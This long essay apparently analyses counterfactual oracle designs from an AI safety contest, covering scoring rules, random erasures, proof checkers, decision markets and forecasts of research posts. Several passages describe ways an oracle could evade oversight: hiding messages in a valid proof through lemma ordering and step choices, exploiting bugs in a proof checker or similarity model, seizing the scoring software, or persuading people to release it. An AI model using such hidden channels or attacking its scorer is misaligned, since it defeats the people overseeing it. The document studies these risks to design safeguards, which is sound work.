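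The discussion led Dai to a partial remedy. Attacks don't always succeed, so the oracle can still forecast a failed attack, and users can treat that as a warning. Suppose the chance of an attempt is 20%, and nine attempts in ten destroy the scorer. A failed attempt then has a chance of 2% and a quiet week has a chance of 80%, so the oracle gives a failed attempt a probability of 0.02/0.82, or about 2.4%. Users who know that nine attempts in ten succeed can work back from this to the 20%, but other users have only a hint. Dai cautioned that the real attack might have a high probability of success.

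Another suggestion in the thread uses the blind spot to measure danger. After an erasure, the users choose at random how much to spend on defending the scorer that week, and the oracle has to forecast the amount. Suppose they toss a fair coin between a small budget, with which the scorer has a 20% chance of surviving, and a large one, with which it has an 80% chance. Among the weeks in which the scorer survives, four in five had the large budget, so the oracle forecasts the large budget with a probability of 80% instead of 50%. From this gap, the users learn that the week is dangerous and that the money makes a difference. A trained oracle will have seen few such weeks, so it could only do this if it understood the danger well enough to work out the effect on survival.

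### Facts already on file

In *Contest*, James Miller proposed a question about an experiment from five years earlier, in which researchers gave various treatments to 100 mice with various cancers and recorded how long each mouse lived. Without seeing the records, the oracle has to write a program that takes a plain-language description of a mouse, its cancer and its treatment, and estimates how long the mouse will live. After an erasure, an automatic checker runs the program on descriptions of the 100 mice. The score depends on how accurate the estimates are and how short the program is.

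The second condition stops the oracle from submitting a copy of itself as the program. Without it, people might run an unrestricted oracle, believing it was a medical calculator. The condition also makes the task harder, because a program that understands any plain-language description can't be very short. A form with fixed boxes for the type of cancer, the drug and the dose would allow a much shorter program.

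Using recorded facts removes the wait, except for the time it takes to run the program. Nobody has to commit to running the mouse experiments either, because they are already finished. An entrant who wanted an oracle to rank experiments pointed out that if the experiments are finished before anyone switches the oracle on, it doesn't have to rely on a promise that people will carry them out.

A reader can't change how long a dead mouse lived, so Armstrong and O'Rourke's ban on asking a second oracle a question whose answer was erased is unnecessary here. After an erasure, the users can immediately ask another oracle the same question, so they can use a much larger ε. With ε at 50%, they would need two attempts on average to get an answer they could read.

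Questions that a program can score within minutes could even do without the random draw. The program can score every answer, shut the oracle down and only then show people the answer. This settles the oracle's reward before anyone reads the answer, which is all the random draw was meant to achieve. Like the original design, this assumes that the oracle cares only about the current episode.

The disadvantage of an archive is that people care about newer cases than the ones it can score, so Dai's argument for an unpredictable draw in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* does not apply to it. A program that is accurate for the drugs in a five-year-old experiment may be badly wrong about a drug invented last year, and the score would not show it.

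In Miller's other entry of this kind, the oracle writes a program that takes some training data and a learning program, and estimates within one minute how well the learning program would perform after a month of training on a given type of computer. The checker compares the estimate with the result of an actual month-long run, and again rewards accuracy and shortness. If the run has already finished, the score arrives in about a minute. One computer could use the oracle's program to screen 43,200 designs in a 30-day month, the time it takes to train one. The best of those estimates is likely to be too high, because the search favours designs whose performance the program overestimates, so it would be sensible to train the top few for real.

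A recorded fact is a good test only if the oracle doesn't already know it. An oracle that has read the published results of the mouse experiment can write a program that contains them. Any test that uses past events has the same problem. A system trained on text from 2021 may do extremely well on questions about 2020, but that is little evidence of how well it will do on questions about next year. Letting it search the web makes this worse, since someone may have updated an old page after the event. The choice of questions can also hint at the answer, because people are more likely to ask whether a minister resigned if there was a scandal. Private records such as a laboratory's unpublished measurements are safer, but the users have to keep them private until after the test.

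### Answers a program can check

A program can also test some oracle answers directly. Giammona proposed asking a counterfactual oracle for a proof of an important theorem, perhaps one of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a reward of $1 million each. The proof would be in a formal language, so a program could check every step. Lean, a system for writing and checking such proofs, seemed the most promising choice. The oracle's loss is 0 if the checker accepts the proof and 1 if it does not. Readers gain a proof that mathematicians have failed to find, and they can verify it by running the checker.

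Giammona warned that the proof might be impossible for people to understand, and that the oracle might exploit a bug in the checker instead of proving anything. Using several different checkers would reduce the second risk. The entry also assumed that people would first put existing mathematics into a form the software could use, which was a large job in 2019.

Another entrant scored the same kind of question differently, giving 1 for a correct proof, minus infinity for a false one, and 0 for silence. A reader who runs the checker can't be fooled by a false proof, but the penalty still matters when the oracle can't find a correct one. Under Giammona's rule, every failed answer has a loss of 1, so the oracle has no reason to prefer a blank answer to any other failed one. Under the new rule, it does best by staying silent. An infinite penalty would silence an oracle with even the slightest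 doubt, but a finite one can also work. With a penalty of 9, the oracle does best to answer whenever its chance of being right is above 90%.

A reliable program that checks the oracle's own text avoids two problems in another entry, which relied on human checkers. The entrant worried that a text from the oracle might persuade people to release the oracle. After an erasure, people would therefore check a randomly generated text of n bits instead, and the oracle would get a point only if the random text was correct and matched its answer. If p is the chance that the random text itself leads to the oracle's release, a correct answer has an expected reward of p + 1/2ⁿ and any other answer has one of p. The correct answer is best, but for an answer of 100 bits, about 12 characters, the difference is about 1 in 10³⁰, too small for any system that learns from experience to detect. The entrant also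 admitted that people might mark a wrong text as correct if it was persuasive enough.

Besides proofs, Giammona suggested asking for a program that plays a game. The scorer makes it play against a chosen opponent and gives a reward of 1 if it wins more than half the games. Luck affects the results, so the program needs to play many games, and it can play thousands quickly. With 100 games, the share of wins typically varies by 5 percentage points, and a player no better than its opponent would pass nearly half the time. With 10,000 games, the share varies by half a point. A program may also beat a single opponent just by finding a peculiar weakness in it. Giammona proposed using a group of opponents, or a set of games in which the program has to beat the best existing player of each.

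A third task is to compress data. The oracle receives a string of characters and writes a program that prints it. The oracle gets a large penalty if the program prints the wrong string or takes too long, and otherwise a reward that grows as the program gets shorter. The idea rests on the minimum description length principle, under which the best explanation of some data is the one that allows the shortest complete description of it. Writing out the first million digits of π takes over 3 million bits, but a program of a few lines can calculate them, and it shows the reader the pattern. If a string has no pattern, the program has to contain all of it.

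Compression also helps with a question that Giammona did not know how to score automatically. People could ask an oracle to find new phenomena in existing data, such as astronomical records, which seemed safer than asking it to propose new experiments, but the oracle could report trivial patterns. One solution is to reward it for each bit it saves compared with the best existing program for compressing the same data. A pattern that astronomers already use would save nothing. The score would still not measure whether a theory is true, and Giammona warned that a false theory could fit every existing observation and lead people to do something dangerous.

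The entrant who suggested compression thought a counterfactual oracle could solve any problem whose solutions a computer can evaluate, including protein folding. A proof checker applies the rules of logic, but a program that rates a folded protein relies on an approximate model of its physics. The oracle would find the shape that scores best under that model, which may not be the shape the protein actually takes.

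### Hidden messages in a proof

One participant suggested selling the oracle's solutions to mathematical problems and spending the money on AI safety research. Another asked why this was better than predicting share prices. The reply was that solving mathematical problems gives the oracle less access to the world and less reason to manipulate its owners, whereas an oracle that forecasts prices might cause a crash to earn its reward. The suggestion assumed that a correct proof in a formal language could not contain a hidden message.

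Armstrong answered that this is never safe to assume. He could easily hide a message in a valid proof himself by adding unnecessary steps and lemmas (smaller results used in the proof). Even without additions, a proof involves many arbitrary choices. Twenty independent lemmas can appear in any order, and their order can encode about 61 bits. If one step in five of a 10,000-step proof can be written in two equally good ways, those choices can encode 2,000 bits, or about 250 characters.

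Two valid proofs earn the same reward, so the oracle neither gains nor loses reward by hiding a message in its choice between them. The danger comes from a system that has an aim beyond its score, because it could use such arbitrary choices to pursue that aim without losing any reward.

Gurkenglas proposed demanding the shortest proof, which would leave no room for unnecessary steps. The oracle would also have to prove to the checker that no shorter proof exists, and people would never see this second proof. Meeting this demand may be impossible in practice, because there are around 10¹⁶⁹⁷ texts shorter than 1,000 symbols in an alphabet of 50, and no known general method rules them all out without something close to a search. Another proposal was to run several oracles and take the shortest proof any of them finds, but this shows only that the proof is the shortest so far. If several proofs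 are equally short, the oracle can still choose among them, so another participant suggested requiring the one that comes first in a fixed order, like that of a dictionary.

The participant who had suggested selling proofs then entered a more elaborate scheme. A random number of oracles, with different starting conditions and no information about the outside world, work on the same problem. A program shows their answer to people only if they all agree, and deletes everything otherwise. The participant reasoned that honest oracles will agree because there is one truth, while lying ones will lie in different ways. Another participant objected that lying oracles might also agree, if one lie benefited them most. Honest oracles would also rarely write the same long proof word for word, so the program would delete most of the honest work unless each oracle had to give its proof in one standard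 form.

The scheme also included an oracle trained to detect hidden messages. Someone asked how to get training examples without first running a dangerous oracle. The entrant replied that researchers could plant their own messages in proofs, but the detector would then catch only similar messages.

The simplest protection is to show people only the verdict. A checker reads the proof, reports whether it is valid and deletes it. As one reply noted, the checker doesn't need to be another AI, because an ordinary program can apply the rules of logic. If the proof is valid, readers learn only that the theorem is true, and they can rely on it in later work. They don't learn why it is true, and mathematicians often value a proof's method more than its result. A mathematician who wants the method has to read the text and accept the risk.

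### Automatic questions and formal proofs today

In 2019, people had to write most forecasting questions and look up the outcomes. Language-model agents can now write thousands of clearly specified questions and find the answers on the web months later. This makes a batch of questions like the one from Metaculus much easier to assemble. More capable models also get better Brier scores on the agents' questions, and new questions about the future avoid the leakage that spoils tests on past events.

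The automatic scorer still records the wrong outcome for roughly one question in twenty. These errors distort the oracle's forecasts, because it forecasts the recorded outcome, which may differ from what happened. If 5% of outcomes are recorded wrongly at random, the best forecast for an event with a 99% chance is 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 94%. The best forecast is 5.9% for an event with a 1% chance and 5.1% for one with a 0.1% chance, so readers who want a warning of rare disasters could hardly tell the two apart. A scorer that reads the web is also easier to influence than one that subtracts two numbers, since anybody can post a false report.

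AI systems now also write formal proofs in Lean, so people can use the kind of question that Giammona proposed without building a counterfactual oracle. The checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. In Lean's arithmetic for natural numbers, for example, subtraction stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0 and 2 − 3 + 3 is 3. A careless translation of a conjecture about differences can therefore produce a different claim that is much easier to prove. The two-day peace treaty example has the same problem, although the scoring here is otherwise nearly perfect. Someone who understands the subject has to read the statement, even if nobody reads the proof.

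## Questions about which action would work best

When outcomes come from prices, archives or proof checkers, the oracle's answers can be scored against them whatever its users do. For a question about an untried action, such as a new treatment, there is an outcome to score against only if the users keep a promise to try the action after the oracle's answer is erased. Without that promise, every answer gets the same score.

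The promise also has to specify how patients are assigned to treatments. Suppose drug A cures 80% of mild cases and 30% of severe ones, while drug B cures 90% and 40%. B's cure rate is ten points higher in both groups. The users promise only that, after an erasure, doctors will prescribe both drugs as they see fit. If 90% of the patients given A are mild cases and 90% of those given B are severe, A cures 75% of its patients and B cures 45%. An oracle that forecasts both figures perfectly makes the worse drug look 30 points better. If a coin flip decides which drug each patient gets, and half the patients are mild cases, the figures are 55% for A and 65% for B.

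### Choosing among a million projects

Armstrong's main example in *Contest* applies the same idea to funding AI safety research. The users have a million projects to choose from. They commit that, after an erasure, they will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare the results. They ask the oracle which team it expects to outperform the others most consistently. If there is no erasure, they read the name and can fund that team.

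Armstrong did not spell out the scoring rule. A natural one pays 1 if the draw includes the named team and that team beats its rival, and 0 otherwise. If w is the chance that the named team beats a randomly drawn rival, and N is the number of teams, the expected reward is

ε · (2/N) · w

With ε at 1% and a million teams, the factor in front of w is 0.01 × 0.000002, or two in 100 million. If the rule counts only the first team drawn, the factor is one in 100 million.

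Like ε, that factor is the same for every answer, so it does not change which answer an ideal reward maximiser would choose. If the best team would beat a random rival 90% of the time and the next best 89% of the time, naming the best team instead of the next best adds only two ten-billionths to the expected reward, but an ideal maximiser would still name the best team.

A system that learns from its scores would get almost no useful feedback, because only one erasure in 500,000 tests the team it named. At two teams per erasure, the users would have to fund a million teams for a year, on average, to get one informative score. At $100,000 a team, that would cost $100 billion. In the discussion of a different entry, evhub conceded that any approach that relies on training data would not work with a reward this rare.

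### A forecast for every team

The users can get far more from each erasure by asking for a predicted rating of every team, on a scale from 0 to 100, instead of a single name. Judges rate the two funded teams at the end of the year, and the scorer compares those ratings with the matching forecasts:

R = I_E · (S(F_A, o_A) + S(F_B, o_B))

Armstrong and O'Rourke give the same formula for many questions under one erasure, except that here the reward counts only two terms out of a million. The oracle can't tell in advance which two will count, so it does best by giving an honest forecast for every team. If there is no erasure, the users read the whole list and fund the team with the highest forecast.

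Every erasure now yields two useful scores, a million times as many as before, when only one erasure in 500,000 yielded one. A given team's forecast still gets a score in only two episodes out of 100 million, so the gain depends on whether the system can apply what it learns about one team to another. The small network in the 26-company experiment could not be expected to do this, because its only input was which company the question was about. A system that reads each team's plans and past work could use one team's failed project to predict how a similar one will go.

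A hundred erasures would supply 200 ratings, mostly from ordinary projects, but the users care about the very best. The chance that 200 random teams include even one of the top 100 is about 2%, so the oracle has probably never been scored on the kind of team that gets the highest forecast in the list.

An uneven draw would help. For example, the users could take half their draws from the thousand teams with the strongest publication records. This is safe when every team has its own forecast, because a team's chance of being in the draw multiplies only its own score and doesn't change its best forecast. It would not work for the version that asks for a single name, because naming a team with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being in the draw and a 60% chance of winning would give the oracle a far higher expected score than naming one with a 1-in-a-million chance of being in the draw and a 95% chance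 of winning.

In both versions the oracle forecasts what people will think after a year. A project that needs ten years to show its worth will rightly get a low forecast by this measure.

### Why the draw has to be random

Suppose the users find a random draw wasteful and promise instead that, after an erasure, a committee will visit the applicants and fund the two it likes best. One obscure team has a 10% chance of having made a breakthrough. Its rating after a year will be 90 if it has and 20 if it hasn't. The committee would find out which on its visit, and would fund the team only if the breakthrough is real. Another team is certain to get a rating of 60.

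The scorer sees a rating for the obscure team only when there was a breakthrough, so the oracle's best forecast for it is 90. A reader who compares 90 with 60 and sends the money without a visit will get an average rating of 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 20 = 27. If the project had been picked by random draw, the two forecasts would have been 27 and 60. When the committee picks, the forecast reflects both the project's merit and the committee's reasons for picking it, and a reader who doesn't know those reasons can't separate the two.

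The committee does no harm if it relies only on information the oracle also has, because its choice then gives the oracle no new information about the team. But the users would have to be sure they had given the oracle everything the committee knew, including its impressions from the visit, and a random draw removes that requirement.

### Why the scorer cannot follow the oracle's advice

Funding random teams may seem unreasonable when the oracle has just named the team it expects to do best. Instead, a program could read the erased answer and fund that team without any person seeing the name.

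But the argument that the oracle's forecast is honest relied on its answer having no effect on the outcome after an erasure. A program that moves money according to the answer gives the answer an effect, just as a human reader would. The oracle is then rewarded for causing a good result by any means. If it can only name a team from a list, the damage is no worse than the worst choice on the list. This is in effect a low-bandwidth oracle, for which Armstrong had a separate version of the question. If it can write a plan or design a molecule, its best answer is whatever text leads to the highest score once somebody carries it out, even if that text interferes with the scorer.

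One entrant generalised Armstrong's draw to any list of allowed answers. After an erasure, the users carry out an answer drawn at random from the list. The oracle earns that answer's score if it gave the same answer, and minus infinity otherwise. Using minus infinity is a mistake, because when the list has more than one answer, every choice has some chance of a mismatch and so an expected reward of minus infinity. Replacing it with any finite constant fixes the problem, because the chance of a mismatch is the same for every answer.

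The entrant admitted that this is no safer than an ordinary low-bandwidth oracle. But the users almost never have to work out a score, so they can run many oracles in sequence and join their short answers into a long one. In the entrant's example, each oracle adds a piece of advice on building a better processor. If an erasure occurs, the users stop, build the processor with the advice so far and measure its performance. With ε at 1%, they have an 82% chance of getting through twenty pieces without an erasure. However, if each piece comes from a list of a thousand, an oracle's own answer gets tested in only one episode in 100,000.

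The entry in which people check a random text of n bits is an extreme case of the same idea. A list of a million projects corresponds to about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, and every further ten bits make a match about a thousand times rarer. Asking for a forecast of every option would not fix this entry, because nobody can write out forecasts for 2¹⁰⁰ texts. Practically every text in a random sample would be wrong, so the scores would all be the same. The learner can at least learn something from two random projects, because projects differ in merit and even poor ones get a rating.

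### Actions that people propose

Several of Wei Dai's entries avoid the draw by having people choose the action before the oracle answers, so that the oracle only forecasts the result. One entry asks how a target, human or machine, would respond to a particular hacking or phishing message. After an erasure, the users send the message and the scorer compares the forecast with the actual response. Dai considered this safer than training a system to write such messages by trial and error, because people write the candidates and can leave out any that might cause psychological damage or copy themselves. He also thought it might work better than imitating a human hacker, since the oracle might understand the target better than a person does.

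Every erasure tests the answer here, so if the chance of erasure (ε) is 1%, the oracle is scored on average once in 100 episodes, compared with once in 50 million when it names one team out of a million.

Letting people choose the action does not bias the forecast, because they choose it before the erasure draw and carry it out after every erasure. Their reasons for proposing the message apply equally in the episodes where they read the forecast. The bias returns if they can still drop the action on the day, because the forecast is then scored only on actions that still looked good.

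Dai extended the pattern in an entry where a committee goes through a list of actions, asking the oracle what would happen if the committee took each one. After an erasure, the users carry out that action and the committee records what happened. He first had the committee write a description and later suggested a numerical score. The committee can then choose among the actions with the best forecasts, which Dai described as a kind of quantilizer, a system that picks from the better part of a range of ordinary actions instead of searching for the most extreme one. With a hundred proposals, the committee gets roughly the best of its own hundred ideas. An unrestricted search might find a better action, but it might also find one that no sensible person would propose.

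The users must be willing to carry out any proposal on the list, even if its hidden forecast is bad. As with the competing companies, one draw should cover all the forecasts. If the users then pick one proposal at random to carry out, the method becomes Armstrong's scheme with a hundred options instead of a million.

### Treaties that nobody can sign

One contest entry would have the oracle draft a nuclear arms agreement and score it by the number of countries that sign. After an erasure, nobody has read the draft, so no country can sign it. If the scorer sends the draft to foreign ministries, the oracle is rewarded for persuading them, which carries all the dangers of an ordinary oracle. If diplomats write their own treaty instead, the number of signatures doesn't depend on the oracle's draft, so the oracle has no incentive to draft well.

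A second treaty entry uses three counterfactual oracles to draft agreements on goals such as reducing deaths from starvation or detecting asteroids better. A low-bandwidth oracle then picks the draft most likely to achieve its goal, and the oracle that wrote it gets a reward. The reward therefore favours whatever text gets picked. The entrant worried that the scheme might break the contest's rules, but only because it used so many oracles.

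Dai's pattern would turn these into a question that can be scored. Diplomats write twenty drafts, the oracle forecasts the number of signatories for each, and after an erasure the government formally proposes one of them at random. A government seems unlikely to keep this promise. Suppose it would go through with a mild draft 90% of the time and a bold one 10% of the time, and that the mild draft would win 30 signatures if proposed and the bold one 50. The best forecasts are then 27 and 5, which depend more on the government's willingness to propose each draft than on how many signatures the draft would win.

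### A vote after deliberation

Citizens' assemblies are easier to arrange. In one entry, a country plans to bring together 100 randomly selected people for two days every fortnight to discuss a law with experts, interested parties and one another. At the end they choose among several versions of the law by approval voting, in which each member can support as many versions as they like. The oracle forecasts how the votes will be distributed, assuming no member ever sees the forecast, and is penalised for each vote it gets wrong. The entry was modelled on Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens, which considered abortion.

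The entrant saw the forecast as a stand-in for what a society would conclude if it had time to think, and did not claim that the conclusion would be superhuman or even right. The method seemed better suited to moral questions such as euthanasia than to technical ones such as the rate for a particular tax bracket. The entrant also found mixing AI with lawmaking a little suspect, and thought the question might be most useful as a test of whether an AI system's moral judgement resembles people's.

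If the assembly is going to meet anyway, the commitment requires nothing extra, but the forecast only gives users the result sooner. Forecasting saves much more if the users ask about a hundred laws and promise that, after an erasure, they will convene one assembly on a law drawn at random. The random draw matters here too, because governments are likely to convene assemblies on subjects where the parties are stuck or opinion has shifted, and votes on those subjects would be a poor guide to the other laws on the list.

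If the penalty is the same for each vote the forecast is off by, the best forecast is the median. For example, if there is a 70% chance that 60 members will support a version and a 30% chance that only 20 will, the best forecast is 60, although the average is 48. The forecast is also about what informed citizens would prefer, and they may not prefer the version that works best.

### The same problem in betting markets

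In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which people bet on an outcome and get their money back unless a certain decision goes ahead. A company could run one market on its share price if it dismisses its chief executive and another on its share price if it does not, then choose the option with the higher price. Hanson calls government by this method futarchy.

The blogger Dynomight (2025) objects in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that such prices reflect what tends to accompany a decision, which may differ from what the decision causes. The market estimates P(A | B), the chance of A given that B happens, while a decision-maker needs P(A | do(B)), the chance of A if somebody brings B about. Suppose dismissing the chief executive would help the company slightly, but the chair would do it only out of a hatred that might lead her to harm the company in other ways. The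 price conditional on a dismissal would then be low, even though the dismissal itself would help. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* had made the general point in 2015.

Letting the market decide does not remove the problem. Dynomight imagines a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. A contract on each coin pays $1 if that coin lands heads. The organisers flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund the bets on the other. A trader should pay more for the trick coin's contract, even though that coin is less likely to land heads. If others discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund, and if they discover that it always lands heads, the contract will pay $1.

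Bolton Bailey tried this on the forecasting site Manifold, as *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* recounts. The organisers were to reveal what the trick coin was a day before the market closed, and until then traders bid its price far above the other coin's. The prices were right by the close, but Dynomight described a variant in which they would be wrong. Each day there is a 1-in-30 chance that the market settles at once and a 1-in-30 chance that the organisers reveal what the coin is. If U is the price of the trick coin before either happens, a trader breaks even when U = 0.59 + 0.205U, which gives about 74 cents instead of the correct 59.

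Dynomight also proved that no payout rule can fix this if a low price always cancels the bets. Two traders may agree about every case in which the bets stand but disagree about the cases in which they are cancelled. Under any rule, both traders expect the same payout, so they bid the same despite their different beliefs. An oracle scored only on the teams a committee would fund has a similar problem, because its predictions about the other teams never affect its score.

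In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the prices in both coin markets are badly biased but thinks the problem is avoidable. It occurs only when new information comes out after traders set the price and before the decision. He suggests letting people with inside information trade and announcing a decision just before making it. If the right moment is uncertain, markets can run at each possible moment, with "wait" as one of the options. He adds that conditioning on random decisions also works. Giving a counterfactual oracle everything the committee knows is equivalent to admitting insiders, and Dai's pattern, where people settle the action before the oracle answers, is equivalent to deciding promptly.

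Randomisation is the more general remedy, and *Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) had already proposed it for markets. Suppose the organisers sometimes ignore the prices and choose an action at random, and bets count only in those cases. The trick coin is then worth 59 cents and the ordinary one 60, which is the right order. However, the organisers have to carry out some randomly chosen actions, and traders have to tie up money in bets that will probably be cancelled. The organisers can reduce the second problem by running a thousand markets on different questions and announcing that only one, drawn at random, will count. Since at most one bet can pay out, a trader can stake the same $10 in all of them. An oracle has no money to tie up, but its users still have to carry out the action that the draw selects.

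## Predicting what people would have written

Users can promise their own work after an erasure much more easily than they can promise a treaty or a drug trial, which depends on governments, doctors or a large budget. They can commit to writing a text such as a report or an essay if there is an erasure, and ask the oracle to forecast it. If there is no erasure, they can read in an afternoon what would have taken them months to write. Armstrong liked this kind of question best for a counterfactual oracle, and *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* gives Wei Dai the prize for "any one of" several entries that use it.

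### Next month's best posts

Dai's first entry in *Contest* asks the oracle for the n best posts that will appear on the AI Alignment Forum during some future period. With ten posts and a period of one month, it would work like this:

1. The oracle writes ten posts.
2. If there is no erasure, people read them at once.
3. If there is an erasure, nobody reads them, and the forum's members spend the month writing as usual.
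4. At the end of the month, a program picks out the ten real posts with the most karma, the points that readers award by voting. A machine-learning model measures how similar the oracle's posts are to these, and the oracle's reward rises with the similarity.

The commitment adds almost no work, because the members would have written their posts anyway. Dai thought the scheme could speed up AI safety research significantly and would be safe, since readers would only see posts similar to what they would have written.

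He later generalised it in an entry called "Plagiarize the future", in which the oracle predicts future articles from any newspaper, magazine, journal, website or blog. Readers could use these predictions to prepare for disasters (except those that would stop the scoring), advance a field of research or make money.

This helps most when the text still needs a lot of work and the oracle can predict it. The articles in next month's issue of a scientific journal are already finished, so a reader could ask the authors for copies. A newspaper article takes only a few hours to write, and its content depends on events that the oracle may be unable to foresee. A forum post about a theoretical problem suits the method much better, because it may take weeks of thought and depend little on outside events.

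Another entrant proposed commissioning a book or screenplay to raise public support for research on extending human life, and asking the oracle to predict the finished work. The entrant suggested basing the reward on either sales or the change in opinion polls after publication. Neither gives the oracle a reason to write well, because after an erasure the public reads the human author's work, not the oracle's. Scoring the nuclear treaty by its signatures had the same flaw.

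Scoring the oracle's text by its similarity to the author's manuscript fixes the entry. It also makes the entry safer, because the oracle aims at what this author would have written rather than at whatever text would move the public most. If the erasure probability is 1%, an author's fee of $50,000 would cost the users $500 a question on average. They would not need to make the film, since scoring requires only the screenplay.

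### Asking again after reading the answer

A single forecast of next month's posts brings research forward by a month at most, but repeating the question brings it further forward. Once people have read the ten posts, they can ask for the best posts of the month starting then, and the new forecast will predict what the members would write after reading the first ten.

Suppose people need a week to absorb each batch and wait 30 days for the real posts after an erasure. If the erasure probability is 1%, a round takes 0.99 × 7 + 0.01 × 30, or about 7.2 days on average. In a year they would complete about fifty rounds, each with a month's worth of posts. Reading soon becomes the bottleneck, so an oracle that writes faster would not help.

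Dai used repetition in "Debate prep". The oracle predicts the video, audio or transcript of a coming debate. A candidate prepares with the prediction, and the users then ask for a new prediction of the same debate. They repeat this until the candidate consistently wins in the predictions or an erasure occurs. They must stop at an erasure because the hidden prediction has to describe a debate for which the candidate has prepared with only the earlier predictions. If each round has a 1% chance of erasure, the users have about a 90% chance of completing ten rounds.

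Armstrong also praised an "interesting iterated Oracle idea" of Dai's. He probably meant "Debate prep", although Dai's entry about a committee that can keep asking the oracle questions also fits the description.

The word "consistently" matters in this entry because a team that stopped at the first predicted win would usually stop too early. If a candidate has a 40% chance of winning, preparation doesn't help, and each prediction is one possible course of the debate, drawn at random, then the chance that at least one of five predictions shows a win is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The team would need a batch of predictions in each round, all made before the candidate prepares any further.

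The oracle must also optimize for only one round at a time, or it could use an early transcript to make the debate easier to predict in later rounds.

These forecasts can save less work when the research depends on experiments. Suppose that a forum member would spend the month testing a new training method, and the oracle gives the method a 70% chance of working. The most likely post reports success, perhaps with a full table of results, but the table contains only the oracle's guesses because nobody has run the experiment. A reader can, however, check a mathematical argument by following its steps. Readers therefore gain most from forecasts of work that is slow to produce and quick to check.

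### What a similarity score rewards

Dai's entry doesn't specify how to match the predicted posts with the real ones. If the program compares each predicted post with the most similar real post, the oracle does best by writing its safest guess ten times with small changes. If the program pairs each real post with a different predicted one, ten copies of one guess can match only one real post well, so the oracle has a reason to cover ten subjects.

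A harder problem is that people could write many different good posts. Suppose similarity is scored from 0 to 1, with 1 for an exact match and 0.1 for two posts on different subjects. With two equally likely posts, predicting one of them scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 on average. With twenty, it scores 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145. A general introduction to the field that scores 0.3 against any of the posts is therefore a worse prediction when there are two possible posts, but a better one when there are twenty.

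| What the oracle writes | Average score with two possible posts | Average score with twenty |
|---|---|---|
| One specific post | 0.55 | 0.145 |
| A general introduction | 0.30 | 0.30 |

So an oracle that is uncertain about the subject scores best by writing a vague survey that slightly resembles each post that might have been written, and readers learn nothing from it. New ideas are the hardest to predict, so the score rewards vagueness in the cases where a specific post would be most useful. The same effect produces the forecast of $110 for a share that will be worth either $80 or $140.

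The users can apply the same remedy and ask for probabilities instead of a single text. The oracle supplies a program that gives every possible text a probability. After an erasure, the oracle's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the program gave to the text people wrote. This is a proper scoring rule, so the oracle expects the highest reward when it reports the probabilities it believes. The vague survey now gets a low probability, because nobody would have posted it. If there is no erasure, the users draw a text at random according to the probabilities and get one specific post out of the twenty. It may not be the post that people would have written that month, but if the probabilities are right, it will be as good on average.

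Learning from this score could be slow. If the oracle loses about 5 bits per word on the wording of a post, it loses 5,000 bits on a 1,000-word post, while choosing correctly among twenty ideas reduces the loss by only log₂ 20, about 4.3 bits. Nearly all the feedback would concern style, and the oracle could improve for a long time by writing more like the forum's members without thinking any better.

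Dai himself pointed out another weakness of his scheme, which is that the oracle might write text that attacks the model used to measure similarity. Machine-learning models often give confident but absurd results for unusual inputs, so a capable oracle might find a string of nonsense that the model rates as nearly identical to any good post. Readers would then get the nonsense. In a worse case, the text would exploit a fault in the scoring software and take control of it.

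Dai's fallback was a simpler measure of similarity. A program that counts shared words is much harder to attack, but it ignores which words matter. Adding "not" to the conclusion of a 1,000-word post reverses its meaning but changes only 0.1% of the text, while a post that makes the same argument in other words may score badly. The logarithmic score doesn't need a similarity measure, because the scorer uses only the real text and the probability that the oracle gave it. The scorer still has to run the oracle's program to get that probability, so it must check that the probabilities of all texts add up to no more than 1.

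### Popular posts and good posts

After an erasure, the scorer uses the posts with the most karma, so the oracle predicts popular posts. Readers tend to vote for authors they know, subjects in the news and arguments they can follow in ten minutes. A difficult proof may get few votes even if it is the most important post that month. A post published on the last day of the period will also have had little time to collect votes, unless the program waits a few more weeks before counting them.

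Dai evidently didn't consider karma a perfect measure, because in one of his entries a low-bandwidth oracle picks the forum's most overlooked comment, which judges then score alongside a few random ones. A panel could replace the votes here too. After an erasure, five researchers could spend a week reading the month's posts and choosing the ten most useful. At an erasure probability of 1%, they would do this for one question in a hundred, which averages a quarter of a working day per question for all five combined. The oracle would predict which posts they would choose. The researchers may have blind spots too, but the oracle's users can choose them, unlike the forum's voters.

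### Ten years of thought

One entrant wanted an oracle to predict the asker's opinion of some problem after ten years of thought. The answer would be useful, but the question fails the timing rule, because after an erasure the scorer would have to wait ten years for an opinion to compare with the answer. It also isn't believable that the asker would keep a promise to think about the problem for that long. If the oracle predicted that they would lose interest after three weeks, it would give their opinion after three weeks of thought.

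A one-month version is workable. The person promises that if the oracle's answer is erased, they will work on the problem for a month and write down their conclusions, which a program then uses to score the oracle. With a 1% chance of erasure, this averages less than two hours of work per question. Most people could keep the promise, especially if they were paid a salary for the month.

A group of 120 researchers can do ten years of labour in a month, but because they work at the same time, they have little time to build on each other's results. The person could instead read the forecast of one month's notes and ask what they would write after another month with those notes. Reaching ten years this way takes 120 rounds. An erasure tests only one round, so a small error that carries over from each set of notes to the next might grow without showing up in any score.

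In another exchange in *Contest*, a reader asked how an oracle would work out the importance of coffee to the American economy. Someone suggested asking a counterfactual oracle for an essay on the subject and, after an erasure, commissioning the best possible essay from an expert and scoring the oracle by how similar the two were. They added that this gives only human-level performance.

An oracle scored on how well it predicts an expert's essay is not rewarded for including an insight the expert would have missed, and if the expert would make a mistake, the best forecast contains it. But users choose the expert and the time allowed, so a layman can read what a leading economist would write in three months, which is far better than what he could produce himself.

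The users can also draw many texts from the oracle's probabilities. If the forum has a 1% chance of a breakthrough in any given month, a hundred draws have a 63% chance of including at least one. This works only if the oracle can work out the breakthrough well enough to write it down and the readers can recognise it among 99 ordinary months. A result that no person or group could reach in the time allowed will not appear in any draw.

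### A person consulted once in 100,000 decisions

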